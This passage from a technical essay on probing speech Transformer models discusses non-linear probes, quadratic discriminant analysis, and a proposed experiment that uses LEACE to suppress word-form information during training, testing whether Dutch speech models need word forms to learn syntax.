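separates them almost perfectly. With a circular boundary at r = 3.5, only 0.2% of [t] tokens fall on the wrong side, and no [d] tokens do. The silhouette score would be misleading here even without LDA. A [d] token is closer on average to the [t] tokens than to the other [d] tokens, many of which are on the far side of the ring, so its silhouette is about −0.2.

Categories can also share a mean but differ in spread. If [t] has a variance of 1 along some direction and [d] a variance of 9, the best rule based on distance from the mean classifies 74% of tokens correctly. With 20 independent directions like this, it classifies more than 99.9% correctly. Something similar could happen with [h], which takes much of its sound from the following vowel and may therefore vary more than other consonants.

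Quadratic discriminant analysis can find such differences because it estimates a separate covariance matrix for each category. But the 40 training tokens per phone in the 2026 Dutch study are far too few to estimate one for a Transformer layer. A more practical method is to keep 20 principal components and add their squares and products as 210 extra inputs to the probe, although keeping only 20 components risks discarding the relevant dimensions.

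A small neural network can find more complicated boundaries than a linear probe, but it also memorizes more easily, as Hewitt and Liang's control tasks showed. Its success is also harder to interpret, because a sufficiently powerful probe could recognize a phone from the audio itself. A layer's vectors are computed from that audio, so they can't contain information about the phone that the whole recording lacks. The speech model makes the phone easier to identify, but a powerful probe can score well without that help. Researchers should therefore compare a non-linear probe's scores on the model's vectors with its scores on acoustic features and on the non-speech baseline.

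Whether the model can use information that requires a curved boundary depends on what comes next in the model. A Transformer layer is non-linear and can use such information, as the recovery of erased gender suggests. The recognizers that Krishnan and colleagues tested have only a linear output step after the last Transformer layer, so an ordinary linear probe is a closer match to what the model can use there.

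### Suppressing word forms during training

An intervention during training could also show whether the Dutch models needed word forms to learn syntax. De Heer Kloots and colleagues call the evidence in their 2026 study observational, so they propose suppressing word forms throughout training. They cite similar causal experiments on how text models learn syntax.

They don't specify a method, but LEACE could be one. At regular intervals, the researcher would estimate the differences between word means in each layer and erase them from the vectors before the next layer received them. The estimates would need constant updating because the model could move the information to other directions. They would also need to be based on far more than the study's 250 words, since erasing directions fitted to those words might leave other words identifiable. The researcher should use a separate non-linear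 probe to confirm that word forms stay hard to identify.

The main difficulty is that word forms consist of phones, so erasing the differences between words would also erase much of the information about phones. Syntax might then fail to emerge because the model lacks phone information. The researcher could train one control model with an equal amount of speaker variance erased, and another with as much phone information erased as possible while longer sequences stay readable. The researcher would also compare training losses, since a model that learns less about everything would learn less syntax too.

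If dependency trees still overtook the non-speech baseline at about 50,000 steps, the model would not need readable word forms to learn syntax. If they failed to overtake it only in the model without word forms, that would support the idea that the model has to learn words first. A third version could stop the suppression halfway through training. If syntax then emerged only after word forms had recovered, and after a delay similar to that in normal training, this would be stronger evidence that syntax depends on word forms.
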